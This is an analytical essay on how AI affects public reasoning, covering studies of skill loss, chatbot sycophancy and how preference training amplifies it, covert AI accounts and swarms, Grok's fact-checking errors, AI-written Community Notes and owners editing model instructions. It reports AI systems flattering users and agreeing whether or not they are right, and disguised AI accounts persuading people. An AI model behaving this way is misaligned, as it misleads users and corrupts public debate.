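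The control group had just solved a series of similar problems on their own. No group spent that time on something unrelated, so the experiments can't show whether AI made people worse or only kept them from improving. In the second experiment, 61 per cent of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65 per cent of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, almost the same as the control group. People chose how to use the AI, but these groups had done about equally well on the pretest.

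Low effort and low skill have different remedies. A citizen who knows how to check an argument but has stopped bothering may start again when a decision affects her street, while someone who never learned would first have to learn how.

Some evidence suggests that people fail to acquire skills when they learn with AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a 2025 trial by Bastani and colleagues in which unrestricted AI help improved high-school students' practice in mathematics but lowered their later scores without it. It also describes a trial in which programmers given AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) followed students on an online tutoring system before and after the release of ChatGPT. After the release, students finished word problems faster when unsupervised, but later did worse on supervised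 tests of the same material. Other things changed in those years, but students didn't get faster at supervised work, which suggests AI was the cause.

There is less evidence that experienced people lose their skills. In one study, doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced it, and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients or the workload may also have changed.

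AI can also help people learn. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay under supervision, with or without AI. Students with AI scored higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards, and a smaller gain remained a week later. They had spent less time writing and more time reading and searching for information. The gain lasted among students who used the AI as a tutor and faded among those who had it write for them.

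This fits the results for hints and answers in Liu and colleagues' experiment. People seem to keep what they have worked out or read for themselves, and AI can either free up time for that or do it for them.

Fractions and essays differ from public argument. In the study closest to public argument, which *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* also describes, people judged the accuracy of claims over several weeks. They did better with AI's help, but their accuracy before receiving help did not detectably improve from one session to the next. Their accuracy on new items just after using the AI fell over the weeks.

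Surveys cover a wider range of everyday AI use than experiments do, but they give weaker evidence about its effects. *PAUSE* (2026) summarises a study by Gerlich of 666 people, in which those who used AI more scored lower on critical thinking, especially if they were young. This may be because people who dislike hard thinking use AI more. Lee and colleagues surveyed office workers and found that those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more. According to *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), few experiments have yet measured how well people using AI perform on tasks that require critical thinking.

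More capable systems would give people better reasons to stop checking their answers, since most checks would find nothing wrong. Such systems could also be better tutors. The experiments suggest that the outcome would depend heavily on whether people asked for help with their thinking or for a finished answer.

### Why chatbots agree with their users

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to agree with users whether or not the users are right. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows that a chatbot is likely to say yes both when asked whether films are getting longer and when asked whether they are getting shorter.

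Chatbots tend to agree with users partly because of how companies train them. People compare pairs of answers and choose the better one, and a reward model learns to predict these choices. The reward model then grades the chatbot's answers during training. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic reached this conclusion about AI assistants in 2024.

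Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose people choose the agreeable answer with probability *p* when the two answers are otherwise equally good. In the standard mathematical treatment, training multiplies the odds that the chatbot agrees by

(*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*),

where *β* is the strength of a penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. Take invented values of 0.55 for *p* and 0.1 for *β*, and a chatbot that used to agree half the time. Its odds of agreeing rise from 1 to about 7.4, so it now agrees 88 per cent of the time, although people preferred agreement in only 55 per cent of comparisons.

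Companies can train models against sycophancy, and greater capability doesn't by itself make a model more or less sycophantic. But a more capable model could find a more plausible reason why the user is right.

### What agreement does to people

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on requests for personal advice. The models endorsed what users had done 49 per cent more often than people did. In 2,000 cases where readers of a Reddit forum had agreed that the writer was in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51 per cent of the time. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) gives the example of a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model's reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to a sincere wish to understand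 the relationship.

Cheng and colleagues then had 800 people discuss a quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. On a seven-point scale, those who received endorsement rated themselves about one point more in the right and were half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. Of the messages participants wrote to the other person, 50 per cent contained an apology or an admission of fault after endorsement, compared with 75 per cent after disapproval.

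People didn't see the endorsement as flattery, and they rated the two kinds of model equally objective. In a related experiment with imagined quarrels, telling people that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it, but the advice still influenced them.

Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so their results don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people worse and how much from criticism making them better. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic model with a neutral one in an experiment with 1,099 people. The sycophantic model did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Criticism may therefore account for much of the difference in Cheng and colleagues' results, though they also found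 that people often took neutral answers as endorsement.

The results of studies on politics also depend on which chatbots are compared. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on topics such as gun control and abortion. Chatbots instructed to validate people's views made those views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots instructed to challenge them had the opposite effect. Validation accounted for most of people's enjoyment, but one-sided facts accounted for most of the change in attitudes, so a chatbot could harden someone's views without flattering them. However, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports that chatbots with no special instructions had no effect on political attitudes.

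Conlon and Schwardmann's own experiment is the best evidence against the worry. They gave 1,500 people decisions to make, ranging from investing money to sharing it with a stranger, and asked which option they were leaning towards. Some then talked to an ordinary chatbot. It gave 63 per cent more arguments for a person's leaning than against it, and was agreeable and flattering in all 30 kinds of decision. Yet the people who talked to it moved away from their first leanings, and those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together. They also became slightly more accurate on problems with right answers.

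This is probably because even a flattering adviser mentions some arguments against a person's view. Someone who hears sixteen arguments for her view and ten against it may not have thought of any of the ten before. When the researchers made the chatbot more sycophantic, people's views moved less, but they still didn't become more extreme than those of people who had no chat. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers beforehand what they expected, and 82 per cent thought the ordinary chatbot would push people further apart.

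Most of these problems came from economics experiments, and people had little attachment to their first leanings. They might resist counterarguments more on abortion or immigration. Conlon and Schwardmann also cite evidence from Batista and Griffiths that AI can worsen confirmation bias in another of Wason's puzzles, in which people see the numbers 2, 4 and 6 and have to find the rule behind them. The rule is that the numbers increase. Someone who guesses "even numbers going up by two" and tests only sequences like 8, 10, 12 will keep hearing that they fit. An assistant that suggests more such sequences will make her more confident in the wrong rule.

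Only a few studies have lasted longer than one conversation. Ibrahim and colleagues ran a three-week trial in which most of the 1,364 participants discussed personal matters with an AI every other day. Using a sycophantic model rather than a neutral one made no difference to people's intellectual humility, or readiness to accept that they might be wrong. People who used the sycophantic model became a little less satisfied with their dealings with other people, rating them 5.51 out of 7 instead of 5.70, but spent as much time with them. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to a sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make a friend or relative understand them. These effects are small, but they are what one would expect if easy agreement makes human disagreement less attractive.

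### Whether people will accept a challenge

If users wanted to hear objections, companies would have a reason to supply them. In a study by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They said it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. Those who chose the challenging one tended to say it gave the most objective advice.

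For *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss policies such as a four-day working week with versions of GPT-5.4-mini that had been given different instructions. When a simulated user kept pressing a wrong answer, the version told to put accuracy first answered correctly 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the ordinary version. But participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful, less satisfying and less trustworthy than the ordinary one. It was more likely to lower their confidence, but it didn't change their opinions more often.

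Users don't seem to want unlimited flattery. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the extra-sycophantic versions no higher than the ordinary one, and Conlon and Schwardmann's participants rated such versions lower. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy. Ordinary chatbots may already agree with people about as much as people like, in which case companies have little reason to make them more flattering or more critical.

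Rathje and colleagues' participants also saw chatbots that challenged their views as highly biased and sycophantic ones as unbiased. People who mistake agreement for fairness will tend to avoid the chatbots that could help them most.

### Reasonable parrots

One response is to design AI that argues with its user. Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reasonable Parrots*, take their title from "stochastic parrots", a critical name for language models that predict words without understanding them. They propose systems that remain parrots but make their users reason better. Three principles govern the design:

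- **Relevance:** the system gives arguments that suit the task and its context.
- **Responsibility:** it provides evidence for its claims.
- **Freedom:** it keeps the discussion open instead of closing it off.

Their prototype instructs a language model to play four parrots. A Socratic parrot questions the user's starting assumptions, a Cynical one attacks the user's arguments, an Eclectic one offers other points of view, and an Aristotelian one points out fallacies. The parrots can also argue with each other, and the user decides when to stop.

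In the example, a child asks how to persuade her parents to buy her a new smartphone. Ordinary ChatGPT gave her a strategy and offered to write the speech. The parrots asked why she needed the phone, and she answered that her friends all had new ones and hers was a bit old. One version then identified this as an appeal to popularity, and another suggested she look for ways a new phone would help her education.

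That suggestion shows how the design could go wrong. The child really wants the phone to fit in with her friends, but the parrots encourage her to find a reason her parents will like better. She may learn to argue more persuasively without becoming more honest about her reasons, whereas Mill wanted people to face objections to what they really believed.

Musi and colleagues present sample conversations but no user trial, so nobody knows whether the parrots improve anyone's reasoning. Trials of related designs are fairly encouraging. In Bastani and colleagues' mathematics trial, a tutor that supported students' own work largely removed the harm seen with unrestricted AI. Musi and colleagues cite an experiment in which people made more accurate decisions about graduate admissions when their exchanges with an AI followed rules drawn from theories of deliberation. In another study, an AI gave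 people advice on exercise, and they later made better decisions on their own if it had contrasted its recommendation with an alternative than if it had explained only its own choice.

AI tools can also be designed to leave the work to the user. *Prober.ai* (2026) describes a writing tool that questions students about their arguments but doesn't write or rewrite text. A teacher can require a class to use such a tool, but an adult who finds it annoying can switch to a chatbot that will write everything for them. Liu and colleagues expect tools of this kind to help only slightly while people are tempted by that option.

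A more capable AI could ask much better questions, because it would more often find the real weakness in an argument. It could also use its questions to lead people to a conclusion its owner had chosen, which they might hold more firmly because they thought they had reached it themselves.

### Writing and calculators

People have long worried about tools for thinking. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who feared that writing would make people forgetful and let them seem wise without being wise. Socrates adds that a reader who questions a written text only gets the same words back. He was probably right that people who write things down memorise less, but writing helped criticism far more than it hurt it, because readers could compare arguments from different centuries and find contradictions in them.

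Calculators likewise reduced people's practice at arithmetic and left them time for harder problems. AI could do the same for debate if people used the time it saved to judge arguments, as Contractor and Reyes's students spent more of their time reading. A chatbot even avoids Socrates' complaint about writing, because it can answer questions about what it has written.

The comparison with calculators is weaker in other ways. A calculator does one step, and its user still has to decide what to calculate and what the result means. A chatbot can do all of this, which may leave the user no harder task to move on to. A calculator's answers are also almost always right and don't depend on what its user hopes to hear, so someone who can no longer do long division loses little by trusting it. But people who rely on a chatbot for arguments may have stopped practising the critical thinking they need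 to notice when it is wrong or is only agreeing with them.

Schools dealt with calculators partly by teaching children arithmetic first and banning calculators from some exams. Liu and colleagues think the order matters because pupils need basic skills such as fractions and reading before they can learn algebra or critical reasoning. Schools could do something similar for argument by having pupils defend a view aloud before classmates who disagree. Schools can't test adults like this, so adults will keep the habit of critical thinking only if they still have chances to argue with people who challenge them.

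## Whether public forums stay open, human and independent

Much public argument now takes place on websites where AI systems also post. These forums can support critical debate only if people know whom they are arguing with, false claims are exposed, and somebody keeps finding out what is true. No owner or government should be able to quietly decide what everyone hears.

### Knowing who is speaking

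In 2025 Sun and colleagues ran detection software over more than two million social media posts. Between January 2022 and October 2024, the share it attributed to AI rose from 1.8 to 37 per cent on the blogging site Medium and from 2.1 to 39 per cent on the question-and-answer site Quora, but only from 1.3 to 2.5 per cent on Reddit. The software flagged nearly 2 per cent of Medium posts before ChatGPT existed, and most of those were probably false alarms. False alarms could also account for much of the Reddit figure. A flagged post may also come from a person who asked a chatbot to tidy their English.

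Debate suffers more when no real person is behind a post. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, including Nick Bostrom, warn of groups of AI agents that imitate human social life to manipulate opinion. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which studies the risk in Africa, builds on this work to define an AI swarm as a group of agents that keep lasting identities, share information, adapt to how people respond and pursue a common goal with some independence from their operators. Under this definition, a set of fake personas is not a swarm if human operators still make most of the decisions.

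A swarm of AI-run accounts could distort debate without making a good argument. Suppose 100 residents post about a new incinerator, 60 against it and 40 in favour. Someone then adds 50 convincing fake accounts that support it. A newcomer now sees 90 of 150 posters in favour, so a 60 per cent majority against the incinerator looks like a 60 per cent majority for it. Real opponents may stop posting because they think they are outnumbered.

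There is still little evidence of what such accounts achieve. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, and some claimed to be a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. According to the researchers' unpublished draft, the accounts changed minds three to six times as often as human commenters. The experiment tested disguised AI advocates on users who had come looking for counterarguments. It didn't test a swarm, because the accounts didn't work together.

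Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied a propaganda campaign run through DCWeekly, a pro-Russian website that began using OpenAI's models to rewrite news stories in 2023. The site then published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey participants found them about as persuasive as the earlier ones. This shows that AI made propaganda easier to produce, but not that the propaganda changed many readers' opinions.

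Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could out-persuade champion debaters, but they also point out that online messages differ much more in how many people see them than in how persuasive they are. The main advantage of a swarm of AI accounts may therefore be its reach and its apparent numbers. Better models would make the accounts harder to tell from people and let one operator run more of them.

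### Proving that one is a person

One remedy is proof of personhood, which lets someone show a website that she is a real person. In 2024 Adler and colleagues proposed a version called personhood credentials. An issuer, such as a government office, checks each applicant once and gives her one digital credential. When she joins a forum, cryptography lets her prove that she holds a valid credential without showing which one. She keeps one pseudonym on that forum and has a different one on each other site. The World project already issues a similar credential to people who let a device scan their irises.

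This would have stopped one person from creating the 50 incinerator accounts, unless he could rent credentials from 50 people. But it would not stop a credential holder from posting whatever a chatbot wrote for her.

How much a credential weakens anonymity depends on its design. A nurse who wants to criticise the only hospital in town needs to be sure that the issuer and the forum can't combine their records to identify her. Even if the cryptography is sound, she has to trust that they use it correctly. A forum that bans her can also keep her out permanently, since she can't get a second credential. A government that issues credentials could withhold them from its critics.

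Personhood checks would also exclude AI participants that people might want. If Deutsch is right that an AGI would be a person, a forum that admitted only humans would exclude some people. A forum could instead admit AI accounts, label them, and count them separately from human accounts.

Most laws so far rely on labels. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless this is obvious. Companies must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect it, although systems already on sale have longer to comply. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must generally disclose it. The same applies to AI-written text published to inform people about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. China has required visible and hidden labels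 on AI content since September 2025. Since 2019, California has banned people from using a disguised bot to influence a vote or a sale.

These laws work best on companies that intend to obey them. The operator of a covert swarm will not label it, and rewriting a text can remove its hidden mark. Hackenburg and colleagues also report that labelling messages as AI-generated has not been found to make them less persuasive. But with labels, the newcomer would still know that 50 of the incinerator's supporters were not her neighbours.

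### Asking a chatbot whether something is true

On the social network X, anyone can reply to a post and ask Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, whether the post is true. Grok usually answers publicly within seconds. *@Grok Is This True?*, a study by Renault, Mosleh and Rand, counted about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests to Grok or a rival chatbot, Perplexity, between February and September 2025.

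Renault and colleagues had professional fact-checkers rate some of the same posts. Wack and Warren (2026) report in *Fact-check?* that Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9 per cent of 188 posts, only slightly less often than the fact-checkers agreed with each other (59.3 per cent). An earlier version with 100 posts showed a wider gap, 54.5 per cent against 64.0. People often ask about posts that mix truth with exaggeration, which even experts classify differently.

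Wack and Warren sampled 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Where Grok gave a clear verdict, it judged 51.4 per cent of the posts to be true. Debate suffers when people reject true claims as well as when they accept false ones, and many of these users seem to have doubted something accurate. Some may just have wanted to mock the poster, but excluding requests that looked insincere slightly raised the share judged true.

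Only 30.4 per cent of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link. Another 59.8 per cent mentioned reports or searches without identifying them, and the rest gave no evidence. A reader who gets an answer without an identified source has nothing to check it against, and if she repeats it in an argument, she is appealing to authority.

*@GrokSet* (2026) found that, besides asking for facts, some users asked the chatbot to settle political choices, for example by saying which of three Nigerian politicians it would choose. Its answer to such a question can't be accurate or inaccurate in the way a fact-check can.

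Grok has made serious mistakes during breaking news. In the summer of 2025 it misidentified a photograph of a hungry girl in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Iraq in 2014. DW's *Fact check* (2025) traced the picture to an Associated Press photographer who had taken it in Gaza City days earlier, but many users had already repeated Grok's answer to dismiss the photograph as a lie. AFP's *Grok spews misinformation about deadly Australia shooting* (2025) reports that in December, after a mass shooting at a Jewish festival at Bondi Beach, Grok misidentified the man who had disarmed one of the attackers and labelled a genuine photograph of a wounded survivor as staged.

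Other chatbots make similar mistakes. In February 2026, Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, began testing Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models on claims just before publishing its own articles about those claims. It found 39 major errors in five months, many about fake or mislabelled images. Full Fact chose claims that were already causing confusion, so the count doesn't show how often the chatbots make mistakes in general. Google and OpenAI objected that the charity had used developer versions instead of the products most people use, and Google added that the Gemini models tested were out of date.

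Better models should detect more fake images, but image generators are improving too. In the first hour after a shooting, even a very capable system may find only rumours. Its best answer would then be that nobody knows yet, which is the answer the model gave conspiracy believers about the attempt on Trump's life.

*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) examined 169,137 exchanges from Grok's first months on the platform. It also found that most replies had small audiences and that 76.8 per cent of users called on Grok only once. But the Gaza case shows that other users can spread a reply much further.

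### Correction that both sides accept

X also has a slower system called Community Notes, in which volunteers write short corrections and rate each other's notes. X shows a note under a post only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. A note with 90 favourable ratings from one political side can therefore stay hidden, while one with far fewer ratings from both sides appears. Since September 2025 X has also let AI systems write notes, but people still rate the notes.

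R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study, compared the two kinds of writer up to March 2026:

| Measure | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the public (%) | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| Political notes shown to the public (%) | 15.8 | 5.7 |
| Judged helpful, among notes that got a final verdict (%) | 88.8 | 68.5 |
| Median time to a verdict (hours) | 6.0 | 6.3 |
| Gave at least one web source (%) | 100 | 87.8 |

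AI and human writers choose different posts, so some of this advantage may come from picking easier ones. To account for this, Li and Bakker (2026) compared AI and human notes on the same posts in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*. Their AI system wrote 1,614 notes, and people who had rated every note on a post scored the AI's slightly higher than the human ones.

In Li and Bakker's main comparison, the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than human notes among neutral and left-leaning raters, but only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning ones, on a scale where "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. Raters saw which notes came from AI, so the scores may partly reflect their opinion of AI. Bakker has published with the team that runs Community Notes.

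AI took over a large share of this work within months. Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5 to 10 per cent of the visible notes each day. According to Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3 per cent of the visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026.

X now owns the largest AI writer of Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who work on Community Notes for X's owner, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* that their system wrote 52 per cent of the notes shown in June 2026. They say the number of notes shown each day has risen by 86 per cent since AI writers arrived. Among posts with a visible note, 42 per cent had notes only from AI and 30 per cent only from people.

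The extra notes are valuable because coverage is still poor. Of the 29,294 questioned posts that Wack and Warren matched with Community Notes, only 3.3 per cent displayed a note. The rules also prevent X from showing notes that confirm a post, so only other contributors could see the 2,981 such notes that volunteers had written.

People can rate a note as helpful without knowing whether it's true. Miller and colleagues trained their system to predict which notes raters will like. It discards drafts that it predicts will fail and can delete a published note after as few as three ratings. This saves volunteers' time, but a true correction that one side dislikes is less likely to survive than if a stubborn human had written it. AI mediators trained on people's rankings have the same weakness.

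X's note-writer also runs on versions of Grok. Someone who asks Grok about a post and later sees a note that agrees may think the two assessments are independent, but the same family of models produced both. Requests such as "is this true?" also help determine which posts the note-writer receives. If Grok makes the same error in both places, the main check is the human raters, who may have consulted Grok themselves.

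### What happens to the sources

AI fact-checkers depend on people who have already found out what happened. R Street Institute reports that AI notes typically cite news agencies, broadcasters and fact-checking sites such as Reuters, the BBC and Snopes. After publishing its articles, Full Fact asked the chatbots the same questions again. Several that had called a fake photograph real gave the right answer, often citing Full Fact's work, though others repeated their mistakes.

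The same AI answers can take readers away from those sources. A newspaper pays its reporters from advertising and subscription revenue, which depends on people visiting its site. If a search engine or chatbot gives the substance of an article, fewer people need to visit the site.

In 2025 the Pew Research Center analysed Google searches by 900 American adults. They clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits to results pages with an AI summary and 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 per cent of visits to pages with a summary. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that a short answer can settle, so the summaries probably didn't cause the whole difference.

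Wikipedia has no advertisements, but it recruits editors and donors from its readers. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs it, reported in October 2025 that page views by people had fallen by about 8 per cent compared with the same months of 2024. The foundation blamed AI answers and the popularity of social video. Fewer new editors would eventually mean fewer people checking each other's articles, though an 8 per cent fall wouldn't endanger the encyclopedia by itself.

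Contributions have fallen more sharply on Stack Overflow, where programmers answer each other's questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity there fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared Stack Overflow with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. Both beginners and experienced programmers posted less, so the site lost more than easy questions.

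A programmer may get a better answer sooner from a chatbot than from Stack Overflow. But on Stack Overflow, a stranger could point out a security hole in the answer, and later readers would see the warning. In a private chat, only the programmer can challenge the answer, and she may not know enough to spot the flaw.

Volunteers on X may have reacted in a similar way. In the three months after Grok joined the platform, people requested, wrote and rated fewer Community Notes than expected from earlier trends, according to a working paper by Zhou and Hou described by Indicator. Some other change in those months could explain the drop. R Street Institute reports that human volunteers kept writing between about 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, so the arrival of AI note-writers does not seem to have caused a second decline.

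More capable AI could replace some of these sources. An agent can run code to check whether it works, so it relies on Stack Overflow less than a 2023 chatbot did. It could also read ten years of council accounts and find a payment that no reporter had time to look for. But it can't report what a frightened official would tell only someone she trusts, or what happened on a street without cameras. If a town's reporters lose their jobs, even a better model would have less information about the town, and residents would have fewer established facts to argue about.

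Some publishers now license their articles to AI companies. That may keep large newspapers going, but a village newsletter or an unpaid forum has little to bargain with. So far these deals have resolved the conflict that Farrell and colleagues described, but only for the biggest producers.

### Who decides what a model says

The company that runs a chatbot can change the opinions the chatbot expresses by training the model on different examples, choosing which websites it searches, or editing the hidden instructions it receives before every conversation. Editing the instructions takes minutes and affects every user at once. Because each user sees different answers, users can't compare what they were told as easily as newspaper readers can compare their copies.

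Grok provides the clearest cases. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) notes that in May 2025 Grok began telling users about the persecution of white people in South Africa when they had asked about something else. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's instructions. Musk then announced that he would rebuild Grok because it was too politically correct, and within weeks it was producing antisemitic replies, according to DW. Users of the next version found that it sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering a controversial question.

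Company choices have also produced errors in the other political direction. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after it drew racially diverse German soldiers from the Second World War. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where that made no sense. The errors seem to have been unintended, but they show that even a well-meant adjustment can distort what a model presents as fact.

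Governments also put pressure on AI companies. China's 2023 rules require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and the Chinese model DeepSeek refuses to discuss the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square or repeats the official position. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts after it insulted President Erdoğan. That month President Trump ordered American federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. His order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology to avoid. It covers only what the government buys, but a company that wants federal contracts may find it simplest to change the model everyone uses.

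Owners of AI models don't always get the answers they might like. *@Grok Is This True?* found that in 2025 Grok, like Perplexity, was more likely to rate posts as inaccurate when they came from Republican-leaning accounts, even though Grok's owner had complained about its political correctness. Crude attempts to change a model's opinions may fail if it was trained on a huge body of text and rewarded for accuracy. As companies learn to control their models better, they may be able to change one opinion without causing the absurd outputs that revealed the changes to Grok and Gemini.

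Hackenburg and colleagues note that suppliers could influence public arguments by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Suppliers could do this even if every campaign had equal access to the best model. Suppose a leading model writes strong arguments for a new motorway and weak ones against it. Even if both sides paid the same price for the model, the motorway's opponents would lose votes without anyone seeing why.

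Competition limits this power, because the motorway's opponents could try another company's model, notice that it argued their case much better, and complain publicly. People can also compare Grok and Perplexity, whose verdicts on the same posts agreed only 52.6 per cent of the time. In 13.6 per cent of cases, one rated a post true and the other rated it false.

But people may choose chatbots along party lines, as they do newspapers. *@Grok Is This True?* reports that users who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats. In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, fact-checks by both systems made people's beliefs more accurate. When the researchers revealed which system had written the fact-checks, Republicans and Democrats responded differently to Grok but not to Perplexity. Competition can therefore prevent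 one owner from controlling every answer and still leave Republicans and Democrats relying on different fact-checkers.

Open models, which anyone can download and alter, offer further protection. After DeepSeek released a model that avoided subjects sensitive to the Chinese government, Perplexity retrained it to answer questions about them and published the result, without needing DeepSeek's permission. But a swarm's operator can also remove an open model's safeguards, and most people will never install their own model. Still, a newspaper or university that can run its own model is harder to silence than one that depends on a company's service.

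Outsiders can also monitor the closed models by asking them the same questions every week and publishing any sudden change in the answers. After the South African episode, xAI began publishing Grok's instructions, which makes tampering with them easier to spot but provides no information about training. Full Fact says that no independent body yet checks systematically whether AI services give the public accurate information, and it is developing a test. Such a test would need to include questions on which the parties disagree as well as questions of fact, all set by people independent of both the companies and the government.
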